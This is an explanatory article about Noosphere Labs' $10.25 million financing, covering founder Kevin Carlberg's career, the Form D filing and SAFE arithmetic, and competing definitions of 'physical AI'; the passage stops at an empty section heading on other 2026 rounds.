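# Noosphere Labs: the $10.25 million financing of Kevin Carlberg's physical AI startup

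## The financing and the people behind it

Noosphere Labs is an artificial intelligence startup in the Seattle area. Its founder and chief executive, Kevin Carlberg, specializes in computer simulation and directed AI research at Meta until the end of 2024. On August 10, 2026, the startup disclosed in a Form D that it had raised $10.25 million, the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reported the next day. US companies file this notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling securities in certain private offerings. Trilogy Equity Partners, a venture capital firm in Bellevue, Washington, confirmed that it had led the financing. Madrona, a Seattle firm, separately confirmed "major participation".

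GeekWire reached Carlberg by phone on the evening of the filing, and he said he was not yet ready to share details. The company is in stealth, meaning it is operating without saying publicly what it is building.

Noosphere Labs and Carlberg have published only a few lines about the company. In August 2026 its website was titled "Coming Soon" and read "Human-centered physical intelligence. Built for the world we inhabit." On his personal website Carlberg said he had founded and was running an AI startup in stealth, "focused on physical AI and real-world intelligence". Physical AI is, roughly, AI that perceives, predicts or acts in the physical world. GeekWire explained the company's phrase as AI that helps people interact with and make sense of their physical surroundings, beyond text and images on screens. That reading is sensible, but it is more specific than the wording on either website,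 and "human-centered" could as easily describe a robot that works beside people.

The website spells the name Noösphere, with two dots to show that the second "o" begins a new syllable (NOH-uh-sfeer). The name comes from a 1920s term for a sphere of human thought that surrounds the planet as the biosphere does.

### Kevin Carlberg

Carlberg has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from Washington University in St. Louis, according to The Org's directory profile *Kevin Carlberg*. He received his doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from Stanford in 2011. He then spent eight years in Livermore, California, at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center whose work includes nuclear weapons. He held Sandia's President Harry S Truman Fellowship from 2011 to 2014.

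At Sandia, Carlberg worked on speeding up physics simulations. Detailed simulations can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and he developed methods that replace them with approximations that need far less computation, so engineers can get an answer in near-real time. *Machine-learned reduced-order modeling* (Blonigan, 2019), a presentation to Sandia's external reviewers, credits Carlberg with starting the laboratory's work on these methods in fiscal year 2012 with three people. By fiscal 2019 there were 21. That figure covers a program that spanned several parts of the laboratory and had its own leadership team, so it is not a count of Carlberg's staff. Still, he had experience starting a technical program from very little well before he started a company.

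Carlberg moved to Meta, then called Facebook, around the second half of 2019. He was still speaking as a Sandia researcher on May 23, 2019, the date of his slides on fast simulation, *Nonlinear model reduction* (Carlberg, 2019). A year later he gave a talk with the same title at Argonne National Laboratory, whose announcement, *Virtual LANS Seminar* (2020), introduces him as an AI research science manager at Facebook. GeekWire reports that he worked there for more than five years. He left at the end of 2024, so he must have joined before the end of 2019.

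At Meta he led a team that spanned two research organizations. Reality Labs Research does long-range work on headsets, smart glasses and similar devices; Fundamental AI Research, known as FAIR, is the company's basic research laboratory for AI. Two biographies from these years differ in how they describe the team's purpose. The earlier one, which survives on a course directory as Coursalytics' *Kevin Carlberg*, dates from when he was a manager at Facebook Reality Labs, and gives the aim as using AI to advance augmented and virtual reality. By 2023 he was a director, and the emphasis had moved from the display to the assistant. SIGGRAPH Asia's *Kevin Carlberg*, his biography for that year's meeting of a computer graphics conference, describes a team working toward "human-augmenting AI with wearable computers" in four areas:

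- embodied AI, which concerns systems that have a position in a physical environment and must perceive or act from there;
- multimodal machine learning, in which a model learns from several kinds of data together, such as video, sound and text;
- conversational AI;
- AI-accelerated computational physics, the continuation of his Sandia work.

The second of these areas includes vision-language models, which matter for much of Carlberg's later research. These AI models take images or video together with text and answer in text. For example, one could be given a photograph of a half-assembled shelf and asked, "Which screw goes here?" In a common design, one part of the model turns the picture into lists of numbers in the same form that the model uses for words. A language model then processes the picture and question as a single sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. Such a model can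 describe what someone in a scene should do next, but it produces only text. Moving a robot's arm or deciding when a pair of glasses should speak requires additional components.

Carlberg and his Meta colleagues used models of this kind to study whether an assistant in smart glasses can infer what its wearer is trying to do without being told, a problem close to the 2023 description. They published a benchmark, or standard test, for it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, after Carlberg had left Meta.

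Carlberg announced on his website that he was taking a sabbatical. GeekWire reports that he incorporated Noosphere Labs early in 2026, so the company was well under a year old when it disclosed the financing. He also has an affiliate post at the University of Washington, as an associate professor in two fields, applied mathematics and mechanical engineering.

The company has said little publicly, and Carlberg's record suggests more than one possible product. His fifteen years of work on fast simulation would suit a company that sells engineering software or trains robots in virtual environments, while his last years at Meta would suit one that makes assistants for wearable devices. The phrase "physical AI and real-world intelligence" is broad enough to cover either, or a product that combines them.

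### The directors

A startup's board of directors appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions such as selling new shares. GeekWire identified Carlberg as Noosphere's leader and named two of the directors listed in its filing.

Amy McCullough, a managing director at Trilogy, which led the round, has a seat on the board. A Seattle native, she began her career in Microsoft's treasury department, then spent four years at JPMorgan Chase's investment bank in New York before joining Trilogy in 2007, according to her Trilogy Equity Partners profile, *Amy McCullough*. At the bank, she was an equity analyst who followed more than 35 small and medium-sized technology companies.

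Tyler Simpson, a director of Noosphere, is a Seattle-area software executive who spent 11 years at Microsoft and co-founded Luum, a startup whose software helps employers manage commuting. Simpson's most recent job was at Meta, as a director and technical program manager, a role that involves coordinating several engineering teams toward a release. Simpson and Carlberg were at Meta at the same time, but that does not establish that they worked on the same projects. Simpson's experience would complement Carlberg's research background, though GeekWire mentions no role for Simpson at Noosphere beyond the directorship.

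### The investors and the round

A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies that are too risky for a bank loan. Most firms raise a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and invest it over several years. They expect many of the companies to fail and depend on a few large successes, which pay out when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange.

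Startups usually raise this money in rounds. A seed round is an early sale of shares, usually before the company has significant revenue. If the company does well, a Series A follows, then a Series B and later rounds, normally for larger sums. Each round tends to have one lead investor, which negotiates the price and terms with the company, often puts in the most money, and commonly takes a board seat. The other investors then join on broadly the same terms. Trilogy led Noosphere's round and Madrona participated. Madrona has also been a lead investor. *Madrona Leads Unstructured’s $20 Million Series A* (2023), from Goodwin, the law firm that advised Madrona on the deal, names it as lead investor in the data company Unstructured, alongside Bain Capital Ventures and four other investors.

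Unlike most venture firms, Trilogy Equity Partners invests mostly its partners' own money. Several of the partners made their careers in the Pacific Northwest's mobile phone industry, at companies such as McCaw Cellular, which AT&T bought, and VoiceStream, which became T-Mobile's American business. The firm, founded in 2006, says it has invested over $300 million in more than 100 companies, and that it focuses on the region around Seattle, Portland and Vancouver and invests mostly at the seed stage. It prefers to lead funding rounds, and its first investment in a company is typically between $2 million and $6 million.

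If Trilogy kept to its usual range, it supplied at most $6 million of the $10.25 million, and others supplied at least $4.25 million, or about two fifths. That is consistent with Madrona's description of its own part as "major". But neither firm has disclosed its amount, and Trilogy may have gone above its range. Soon afterwards, Trilogy led a financing of similar size for Kanu AI, a Seattle startup that turns employees' everyday workflows into software, as Cook (2026) reported in September in *Kanu AI emerges from stealth with $11.7M*. Unlike Noosphere, Kanu described its product when it announced the money.

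Madrona, the older of the two firms, marked its 20th anniversary in 2015. Its co-founder Tom Alberg was one of the first investors in Amazon (University of Washington, *Tom Alberg, Amazon, and Seattle's tech scene*, 2015). The firm has offices in Seattle and Palo Alto and specializes in early-stage companies. Madrona says it sometimes helps founders test an idea and launch the company, and otherwise invests from the first seed round onward.

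The backing of two established firms is weaker evidence about the technology than it might seem, because both invest at a stage when there may be little technology to examine. Trilogy Equity Partners says of very young companies that "the team is the strategy", and that it cares less about polished presentations than about how founders think. McCullough also considers the founder's caliber and character alongside the size of the opportunity. On that approach, a former Meta research director with a long publication record could attract $10 million with his expertise and a plan. But Trilogy also says it looks for early signs of momentum, such as customer interest, and it may have seen a prototype or spoken to prospective buyers in private. The investment is good evidence that experienced people think Carlberg is worth backing, though it is unclear which of these considerations persuaded them.

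Trilogy's other investments don't narrow down what Noosphere's product might be either. Those on Trilogy Equity Partners' page about McCullough include an immigration service, a maker of baby monitors, a customer-training platform and a service that arranges property tours. A firm with such varied holdings could back a company making devices, software or robots. Most of Trilogy's companies are in the same area as Noosphere.

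Startup databases call the financing a seed round, but GeekWire does not. One database entry, VCBacked's *Noosphere Labs*, lists a "Seed" round of $10.3 million in August 2026 and describes the company only as a technology firm in stealth. The label is plausible for a company a few months old with no announced product, and it fits Trilogy's usual investments. But no rule fixes how much money makes a seed round, and the sums have been growing. Bishop (2026), in *Madrona’s annual IA40 list shows an AI industry splitting in two*, reported that larger rounds had forced Madrona to raise the funding limits that define early-stage companies in its yearly list of private AI companies.

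One figure that would say more about the investors' expectations is missing. A valuation is the price that a round implies for the whole company. Investors distinguish the value before the new money arrives (pre-money) from the value afterwards (post-money), and two simple relations connect them when the company issues new shares for cash:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

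GeekWire reported neither Noosphere's valuation nor the size of the investors' stake, and the valuation can't be calculated from the $10.25 million raised alone. If the investors received a fifth of the company, for example, the post-money valuation would be $51.25 million and the pre-money valuation $41 million. If they received a tenth, the post-money valuation would be $102.5 million.

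## What the securities filing reveals about a company in stealth

Carlberg would not tell a reporter what Noosphere is building, but because of US securities law, the company disclosed the size of its financing on a public government website. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares or similar investments must either register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. To register, the company must publish a detailed account of its business and finances, which the SEC says is meant to let investors, not the government, judge whether to buy. Registration would be expensive for a startup a few months old and would end any secrecy about its product, so startups almost always use an exemption. The most common exemptions require only a short notice called Form D.

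### The exemptions

One exemption, Section 4(a)(2) of the act, covers sales that do not involve a public offering. According to the SEC's *Private Placements* (2024), the buyers must be financially sophisticated or able to bear the risk, have access to the kind of information a registered offering would provide, and agree not to resell to the public. No rule defines the exemption's exact limits, and selling to even one buyer who does not meet these conditions can make the whole offering illegal.

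Regulation D, a set of SEC rules, offers more certainty because a sale that follows its Rule 506(b) counts as a private placement. The company can raise any amount from any number of "accredited" investors, plus up to 35 others who understand the risks, but it can't advertise the offering. Rule 506(c) allows advertising if every buyer is accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to verify that.

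An accredited investor is, roughly, one the SEC considers able to manage without the protections of registration. A person can qualify with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home, or an income above $200,000 a year ($300,000 with a spouse or partner). A person can also qualify by holding certain professional licenses, and in September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on adding an exam and more credentials. Companies and funds usually qualify with more than $5 million in assets, which most venture capital funds have.

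The two versions of Rule 506 also differ in how much checking they require. Under 506(b), a company needs a "reasonable belief" that an investor is accredited, which can rest on what it already knows about them. Under 506(c), it might verify this by examining tax forms or recent bank statements, or by getting written confirmation from the investor's lawyer or accountant. Under either rule, it is not enough for the investor to tick a box if the company knows nothing else about them, according to the SEC's *Assessing Accredited Investors under Regulation D*. In March 2025, SEC staff made 506(c) easier to use by accepting a way to verify investors without asking for their private financial records, the National Law Review reported.

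Noosphere's offering was too large for Rule 504 of Regulation D, which has a limit of $10 million in 12 months. That leaves Rules 506(b) and 506(c) (SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024) compares all three). Rule 506(b) seems more likely, because the advantage of 506(c) is the right to advertise, which is of little use to a company avoiding publicity.

Under Rule 506(b), the SEC doesn't specify what a company must tell accredited investors, so Noosphere could have shown Trilogy and Madrona a working prototype or only a plan, without publishing either.

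### The notice and its deadline

A company that uses Rule 506 must file Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The 15 days start when the first investor is irrevocably committed by contract, which can be before the investor pays, and a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day (SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024)).

Noosphere filed on Monday, August 10, 2026. If it filed on time, these rules mean that its first sale, when the first investor committed, took place no earlier than Friday, July 24, because fifteen days after that is Saturday, August 8, which moves the deadline to Monday. Negotiations could have begun much earlier.

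The SEC decided in 2008, in *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D*, to make companies file the form online. Anyone can now read a new filing on EDGAR, the agency's public database, so a startup with a one-line website can be in the news the day after it files.

Some companies file late or not at all. This breaks the law, but they keep the exemption, as the law firm BCLP explains in *SEC Enforcement Actions for Failure to File Form D*. In one group of cases, the SEC fined companies a total of $430,000 over nearly $300 million in unreported offerings, the National Law Review reported. The SEC said missing notices make it harder to measure the private market and judge whether its rules work.

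A company can also lawfully avoid filing a Form D by relying on Section 4(a)(2) alone, without using Regulation D. But it then gives up the certainty of Rule 506 and that rule's protection from having to register the sale in each state where it has investors. Noosphere evidently preferred that certainty to keeping the financing private for a few more months.

### What Noosphere reported

Form D is mostly a set of boxes and short fields. The news site RuntimeWire reported the main entries in Noosphere's filing.

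Noosphere Labs gave an address in Kirkland, Washington, across Lake Washington from Seattle and just north of Bellevue, where Trilogy has its office. An address on the form doesn't show that the company has a laboratory or staff there.

A company must name its executive officers, directors and promoters as related persons, but not its investors. The only sign of Trilogy in the filing was therefore Amy McCullough's board seat. The two firms made their roles public in statements to GeekWire.

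**Industry and revenue.** The company picks its industry from a fixed list of broad categories, and the form has no space to describe a product. The company can give its revenue as a range or select "Decline to Disclose", according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Preparing and Filing SEC Form D*.

Noosphere planned to sell $10,499,991 of securities and had sold $10,249,995, leaving $249,996 unsold, or about 2.4% of the plan. Both totals are a few dollars short of a round number, which often happens when investors commit round sums and the company issues whole shares at a price with several decimal places.

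The company may have sold the rest since filing. It would not have to update the form, because changes in the amount sold or the number of investors don't require an amendment (SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017)). An offering that stays open for more than a year does require a yearly update.

Ten accredited investors had taken part by the time of the filing. Trilogy and Madrona would account for two if each invested through a single fund, but venture firms sometimes use several funds, and each can count separately. The others could be smaller funds or individuals. The total averages about $1 million per investor, but Trilogy, as lead investor, probably put in much more than the smallest participants.

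**Clarification.** The total sold includes a converted SAFE, so less than $10.25 million of new cash came in with this round.

### How a SAFE converts

In a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor gives a company money now in return for shares that the company will issue in a later funding round. Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no interest or repayment date. New companies like SAFEs because they are quick to sign and postpone negotiating what the company is worth.

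Postponing the valuation is a risk for the early investor, because if the company becomes much more valuable before the next round, the same money will buy a much smaller share. Many SAFEs therefore include a valuation cap, the highest valuation at which the money can convert into shares. In the common "post-money" version, the cap includes the money from all the company's SAFEs but not the money from the new round.

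An example with invented numbers, which are not Noosphere's, shows the arithmetic. An investor puts $1 million into a startup through a SAFE with a post-money cap of $10 million. Some months later the startup sells 20% of itself to new investors, at a valuation above the cap. The SAFE converts first:

SAFE investor's share before the new round = $1 million ÷ $10 million = 10%

The new investors then take 20% of the enlarged company, so everyone who was there before keeps 80% of their previous share:

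SAFE investor's share after the new round = 10% × 80% = 8%

| Holder | Before the new round | After the new round |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 90% | 72% |
| SAFE investor | 10% | 8% |
| New investors | 0% | 20% |

Real rounds are usually more complicated because companies often set aside extra shares for future employees at the same time, which further dilutes earlier shareholders.

Suppose the new investors paid $10 million for their 20%. The company would then be worth $50 million on paper, and the SAFE investor's 8% would be worth $4 million, four times the $1 million they paid. If the startup included the SAFE in its Form D at the original price, it would report $11 million sold, although only $10 million was new.

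Noosphere's $10.25 million total needs the same correction, but the size of its SAFE is not public. A $250,000 SAFE would mean about $10 million in new cash, while a $2 million SAFE would mean about $8.25 million. The SAFE investor could have been Trilogy, Madrona or an earlier backer of Carlberg. The correction matters less for how much Noosphere has raised since its founding, because the company did receive the SAFE money, just earlier.

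SAFEs normally convert when a company sells shares at a fixed price, so Noosphere and its investors have probably agreed on a valuation and kept it private.

### What the form leaves out

Form D has no field for the company's valuation or each investor's stake. A company also does not have to report how many people it employs, what it is building or whether it has customers.

The only spending the company must disclose on the form is how much of the money will go to the executives, directors and promoters it has named. This disclosure is meant to expose offerings that mainly enrich insiders. It would not show whether Noosphere plans to spend the money on engineers, computing power or cameras.

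The company fills in and signs the form itself. The SEC does not vouch for the information in it, and a filed notice does not mean the agency has examined the business. The filing is good evidence that a sale took place and of its rough size, but weak evidence about almost everything else.

### Degrees of stealth

Startups in stealth vary considerably in what they withhold, and some founders won't name the company. On his personal website, the entrepreneur Zack Anderson describes his current company only as a stealth AI startup in San Francisco that makes "AI software for physical engineering", so readers have no name to look up.

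Sebastian Thrun, who started the Google project that became the robotaxi company Waymo, has disclosed more about his startup, Dulo. He named it at the end of a conference talk in San Francisco and said it was in stealth, very small and "in robotics". Its website describes the work as "foundation models for hardware design", according to The Next Web's *Waymo pioneer Sebastian Thrun is building a stealth robotics startup*. Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The site also mentions team leaders from Waymo, Google Brain and Stanford's AI laboratory. Thrun gave no funding figure, product or launch date.

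Noosphere has disclosed more than Dulo about its funding but less about its work. The size of its round and its two main investors are public, partly because the law required a notice. Its slogan fits too many products to identify a customer, while Dulo's short description suggests that its buyers might be companies that design and manufacture machines.

Companies stay in stealth for several reasons. The most obvious is competition, since a startup with about $10 million could lose its lead if a company the size of Meta learned of a promising idea and assigned a large team to it. In many countries, an inventor who describes an invention publicly before applying for a patent can also lose the right to one. Secrecy makes it easier to change direction too, because the company doesn't have to tell outsiders that its first plan failed.

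Securities law can also discourage a company from seeking publicity while a round is open. If Noosphere used Rule 506(b) and was still selling the last $249,996, an interview promoting the company could have looked like advertising the offering. That might help explain why Carlberg declined to discuss it on the evening of the filing, but it wouldn't explain months of silence about the product.

Stealth makes hiring harder. An engineer with other offers has to weigh a job that the company can't fully describe in public, with part of the pay in shares whose value depends on an undisclosed product. The company can tell candidates more in private, often after they sign a confidentiality agreement, but it has to find them first. Carlberg's former colleagues and his university post should make finding candidates easier for him than for an unknown founder.

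A company can build a sizable team in stealth. The newsletter Stealth Startup Spy lists a robotics infrastructure company in Berkeley, California, that had 60 staff and a $70 million seed round after 21 months. But hiring in secret is hard, because each new recruit gives outsiders another clue. The newsletter tracks experienced people who change their online profiles to say that they have joined an unnamed startup.

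Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from testing a system and customers from reporting problems with it. Investors can examine the company privately, but they mainly judge whether it will make money. If Noosphere were making a device that records its surroundings, for instance, the people around its users might not be able to object until most of the design was settled.

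## What counts as physical AI

The main public clue to Noosphere's product is the term "physical AI", which Carlberg uses on his website. Companies apply it to everything from humanoid robots to software that watches factory machines. *物理AI火了，有那么神吗？* (Wang 汪, 2026), published on the Chinese news site Phoenix, traced the term to a 2020 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. That paper, by researchers at a Swiss materials laboratory and Imperial College London, used it for physical systems that act on their own in unpredictable surroundings and are built with materials science, biology and chemistry as well as computing. Most current definitions leave out the chemistry, and they differ on what the AI has to do.

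### Three definitions

The narrowest definition requires AI to control a machine. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines physical AI as an AI system with sensors to observe the world and actuators, such as motors, to change it. This includes robots and self-driving cars but not chatbots. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the results of the system's actions must affect what it does next. The machine need not look like a robot. The laboratory's examples include a controller for the magnets that hold plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, and traffic lights that change their timing as traffic changes. A simulator or a model that only recognizes objects does not qualify on its own, though either could be part of a system that does.

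NVIDIA's *What Is Physical AI?* says the technology enables "autonomous machines", but its list of applications includes fixed cameras and video software that sends alerts.

A much wider definition covers any AI that interprets measurements of the physical world. Jaime Lien, a co-founder of the startup Archetype AI, says that "robotics is a subset of physical AI", according to AiNews.com's *Archetype AI Targets the Operational Intelligence Gap With Physical AI*. Lien defines the term as AI "grounded in actual physical measurements", such as vibration, pressure, radar or electric current. This excludes a chatbot trained on text but, taken literally, includes software that finds tumors in X-rays.

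The remaining definition concerns prediction. *What Is Physical AI?*, written by Waite and Golota for the investment firm IQT, defines physical AI by "generalizable physical reasoning". The system must learn how the physical world works and apply that knowledge across different tasks, surroundings and machines. A robot arm that repeats one programmed weld does not qualify. A factory simulation can qualify without moving anything, because Waite and Golota allow either machines or people to carry out the actions it recommends. The definition is hard to apply because generality comes in degrees, and it is unclear how much a system needs.

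### Five test cases

The definitions agree about a robot that learns household chores, but not about much else.

| System | Controls a machine | Interprets sensor data | Predicts physical situations in a general way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's robot model | Yes | Yes | To the extent that its skills transfer |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it was built |
| Archetype AI's Newton, used for monitoring | No | Yes | Yes, if it works across machines |
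| Smart glasses that only advise | No | Yes | Yes, if they can foresee the result of a step |
| Physical Superintelligence's AI physicists | No | Not necessarily | Arguably |

Physical Intelligence is one of the companies trying to build what Asplund calls "the brain for physical AI" (*Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*). Robot models of this kind can learn from recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research overview from Meta, reported that such systems could fold laundry or tidy a room, but often only in settings close to those in their training data. That leaves some doubt about how general their physical reasoning was.

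Almost everyone considers a robotaxi physical AI, but Waite and Golota distinguish physical AI from "autonomy", their term for systems engineered for one task on one kind of hardware. A car that relied on hand-written rules for a single city would not count as physical AI under this definition. That seems odd, because moving machines share a problem that justifies grouping them together. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a car may hit something before anyone can intervene. "Hallucination in motion can be disastrous," a speaker said at a panel covered in Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI leaves the screen and enters the real world*.

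Archetype AI describes Newton as a model that combines language with signals from accelerometers, radars, cameras and other sensors, so people can ask questions about what is happening around them. In one project, an energy company used it to detect abnormal behavior in wind turbines with roughly 40 to 60 sensors each. Newton doesn't control anything if a technician then decides what to do, but one of the startup's investors said it could also send commands to building systems and robots. If it adjusted a ventilation system and then measured it again, it would meet even the Shanghai laboratory's narrow definition. That definition classifies whole installations, so whether a model counts as physical AI depends on what its owner connects it to.

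The most important case for Noosphere is smart glasses that give advice but move nothing. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety organization, would exclude them. They write that digital intelligence affects the physical world "only through human hands", whereas physical AI acts on it directly. Waite and Golota would include the glasses because their definition allows for human action. The Shanghai laboratory's definition comes close to including them too, because glasses can see whether the wearer followed the advice and adjust the next instruction. They fall short because they have no motor or other equipment that carries out commands, only a wearer who can refuse.

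Physical Superintelligence stretches the term furthest. The company uses AI physicists, collectively called Emmy, to look for better ways to cool and power data centers before anyone builds them, and to help plan a probe to Alpha Centauri, according to Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026). One of its founders gives the mission as "new physics, at scale" in *Physical Superintelligence*. Here "physical" describes the subject the AI studies, as in "physical chemistry". Predicting how heat will move through a building is physical reasoning, but a system could do this work without a camera or a motor. The company doesn't need to call that physical AI, though others use the term this way. IBM's *The age of physical AI* applies it to Archie, software that helps design industrial cooling equipment.

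Machine control is the clearest boundary for physical AI and the right one for assessing what could go wrong, but it is a poor guide to what a startup means by the term. GeekWire describes Carlberg's team at Meta as working on "physical AI and simulation for wearable computers" and for virtual and mixed-reality devices. Someone with that background could in good faith call an assistant in a pair of glasses physical AI, so the term alone is little evidence that Noosphere is building a robot.

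### Meta's scheme for embodied agents

Fung and colleagues offer a way to put glasses and robots in one category. Carlberg did not co-write their paper, but it comes from the company where he worked on wearable assistants, and it covers the goal-inference benchmark he helped create there.

The paper's term is "embodied AI agents", which it defines as AI systems with a visual, virtual or physical form that can learn from and interact with their users and surroundings. An agent that exists only on the web, with no visible form, does not count. A drone that follows a pilot's commands doesn't either, because it lacks autonomy. The paper divides the agents that do count into three types:

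- Virtual agents are characters on a screen or in a headset, such as an animated therapist or a companion in a game. They speak, gesture and move within a digital scene.
- Wearable agents perceive the world from the user's position through cameras and microphones. They act by "showing" and "telling" the user what to do, or by operating apps and other devices.
- Robotic agents move their own bodies. They may command each joint directly, or choose where a hand should go and leave the joints to a lower-level controller.

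Glasses have no limbs, but Fung and colleagues say a wearable agent is embodied from the user's perspective, because it shares the user's view and the user supplies the body. This is partly a metaphor, since the agent cannot move the user's hands or feel what they touch. But the similarity to a robot is real, because a kitchen robot and a cook's glasses both have to work out what is on the counter and what should happen next.

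### World models

According to the Meta paper, all these agents need a world model. In AI, this usually means a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often in response to a particular action:

predicted next state = model(current state, proposed action)

The "state" is the model's description of the situation, inferred from recent video and other sensor data. It should capture what objects are present, where they are, how they move and what causes what. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that develops world models, says such models let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). LeCun also warns that "world model" is becoming a buzzword. Archetype AI, for example, uses the term for models that mainly explain a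 machine's current state and how it got there.

An agent can use a world model to plan. Fung and colleagues describe a robot arm that does so roughly as follows:

1. An encoder turns recent camera images into a list of numbers that represents the current state. It does the same for an image of the goal.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, each a small change in the position and angle of the robot's hand.
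3. The world model predicts the state after each action, feeding every prediction into the next.
4. The planner measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal, and adjusts the actions to reduce that distance.

In the version of planning that LeCun favors, the agent then carries out only the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. This stops small errors from building up.

The same procedure works for advice. Suppose someone wearing smart glasses is repairing a bicycle and has just removed a punctured inner tube. The next step could be to fit a new tube or to put the tire back on. A world model should predict that putting the tire back on now would leave it with no tube inside, which is further from a working bicycle, so the glasses should suggest fitting the new tube. Each action here takes seconds or minutes, whereas commands to a robot's joints can change every few milliseconds.

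Developers also have to choose what the model predicts. A video model can generate the future scene pixel by pixel, but much of its computation goes into details, such as reflections, that don't affect the plan. LeCun's preferred approach predicts only the compact list of numbers. Meta's Vision-Language World Model describes actions and the states they lead to in text that a person can read and check. In one test of planning assistance, its success rate was 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of methods that prompted an existing model for a plan.

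Fung and colleagues argue that agents need such models because the alternatives have practical limits. An agent that has memorized plans gets stuck when the situation changes, and one that imitates people can only repeat what it has seen. Learning by trial and error in the physical world is slow, and mistakes can be serious. An agent that can try out actions in a model avoids some of these problems.

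This argument is persuasive for robots and for glasses that coach someone through a task, but weaker for virtual agents. A game character has to predict what will happen if it opens a door, but the talking avatars that the paper describes in most detail combine a speech model with one that generates matching faces and gestures. Neither model has to predict what physical objects will do. Such avatars need a model of the person they are talking to. The paper includes this as a "mental world model", the agent's representation of a person's beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions.

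In 2025, AI was much worse than people at this kind of planning. The paper reports results from WorldPrediction, a test in which a system sees the start and end of an activity and has to choose the action that connects them. The best models were right 57% of the time, and 38% when they had to choose a sequence of actions. People were nearly perfect. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are better evidence of what was difficult then than of what models can do now.

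### "Human-centered physical intelligence"

Noosphere's phrase does not make clear what its product is, partly because "physical intelligence" already has several meanings. It is the name of a robotics company, and Archetype AI's chief executive uses it for what the company's monitoring software provides. In mechanics, as the Shanghai laboratory notes, it can also mean abilities built into a body itself, such as a soft gripper's ability to take the shape of whatever it closes on. "Human-centered" could mean that a robot works beside people or that the person carries out the action, and the engineering would differ considerably between the two.

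The largest problem an assistant in glasses avoids is motor control. To pick up a glass, a robot has to estimate the weight, find a stable grip, notice if the glass begins to slip and adjust its force. An assistant can say "pick up the glass" and leave all of that to the wearer. In *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, Kanishka Rao, an engineer at Google DeepMind, explains to Rogers why handling objects is so hard. Rao says a robot that does backflips has to understand its own body, while one that makes scrambled eggs has to understand the world. An assistant in glasses still needs much of that understanding of the world. For example, it has to see that the eggs are about to burn, though it doesn't have to work out how hard to push the spatula.

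A company that leaves the physical work to people doesn't have to build or buy robots, and it can test its product on anyone willing to wear the device. The wearer can also catch bad advice, but the people who need the most help are the least likely to catch it. A beginner rewiring a lamp, for example, may not know which instruction is dangerous.

But the assistant has to work out what the person intends. Someone who takes six eggs out of the refrigerator may be making an omelette, baking a cake or cleaning the shelf. The physical scene is identical in each case, so even a perfect model of how eggs behave would not show which help is useful. Robots have this problem too, but a robot told to clean the kitchen can do the job while its owner is elsewhere. An assistant that only advises leaves the work to the person, so each instruction saves less effort. Fung and colleagues point out that asking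 for help can become as much work as doing the task alone if the wearer has to explain every goal in detail.

The person is also harder to predict than a motor. A wearer may mishear an instruction, ignore it or think of a better approach halfway through, and the assistant has to detect this and plan again. It must also decide when to speak. It has to do all of this on a device with limited computing power and battery life, in rooms where other people are talking.

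This version of physical AI would need a model of the world and a model of the user, working together. The phrase "physical AI" doesn't establish that Noosphere Labs means this version, but the interpretation is attractive because Carlberg's research covers parts of both models.

### A label for raising money

Some people in the field think "physical AI" is mostly a new name for robotics, one more likely to attract investors. A roboticist's blog post, *Robots or Physical AI?* (2025), complains that "robots" no longer excites people or brings in funding, so startups have changed their vocabulary. *A boring definition of Physical AI*, by the venture firm Foundamental, points out that robots have used cameras and other sensors for decades and asks what separates physical AI from a self-driving prototype built in 2015. The firm concludes that the phrase, as NVIDIA uses it, is a very effective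 marketing term.

Martin Hebert, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, told the Associated Press that the term "physical AI" more or less describes what robotics has evolved into. The label also attracts investors. In October 2026, Wang reported that physical AI had become the week's wildest theme on China's stock market, with one company's shares nearly doubling.

One reply is that the technology has changed in a way the older word doesn't convey. Engineers used to specify a robot's motions for each job, and the robot failed when its surroundings varied. Developers now train models whose skills carry over, at least partly, to other jobs and machines. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls both two-armed research robots and a full humanoid, and can change lightbulbs and tie knots. This also answers Foundamental's question about the 2015 prototype, whose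 driving skills could not have carried over to a robot arm. TechRound's *What Is Physical AI?* suggests a weaker reply, that a shared name helps engineers, investors and policymakers talk to one another, but any popular name does that, including a misleading one.

The reply justifies the term only for companies whose systems have that ability. Outsiders can test for it by giving a system an unfamiliar task or a different device, but Noosphere has released nothing to test. Its investors, however, negotiated in private and could ask what the slogan meant, so it probably did less to persuade them than Carlberg did.

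## How large the round is among physical AI financings

Noosphere's $10.25 million is a lot for a seed round but little for a physical AI company. The median American seed round in the first half of 2026 was $3 million. But three robotics startups raised between $71 million and $300 million that year in rounds also labeled "seed".

### Other rounds in 2026

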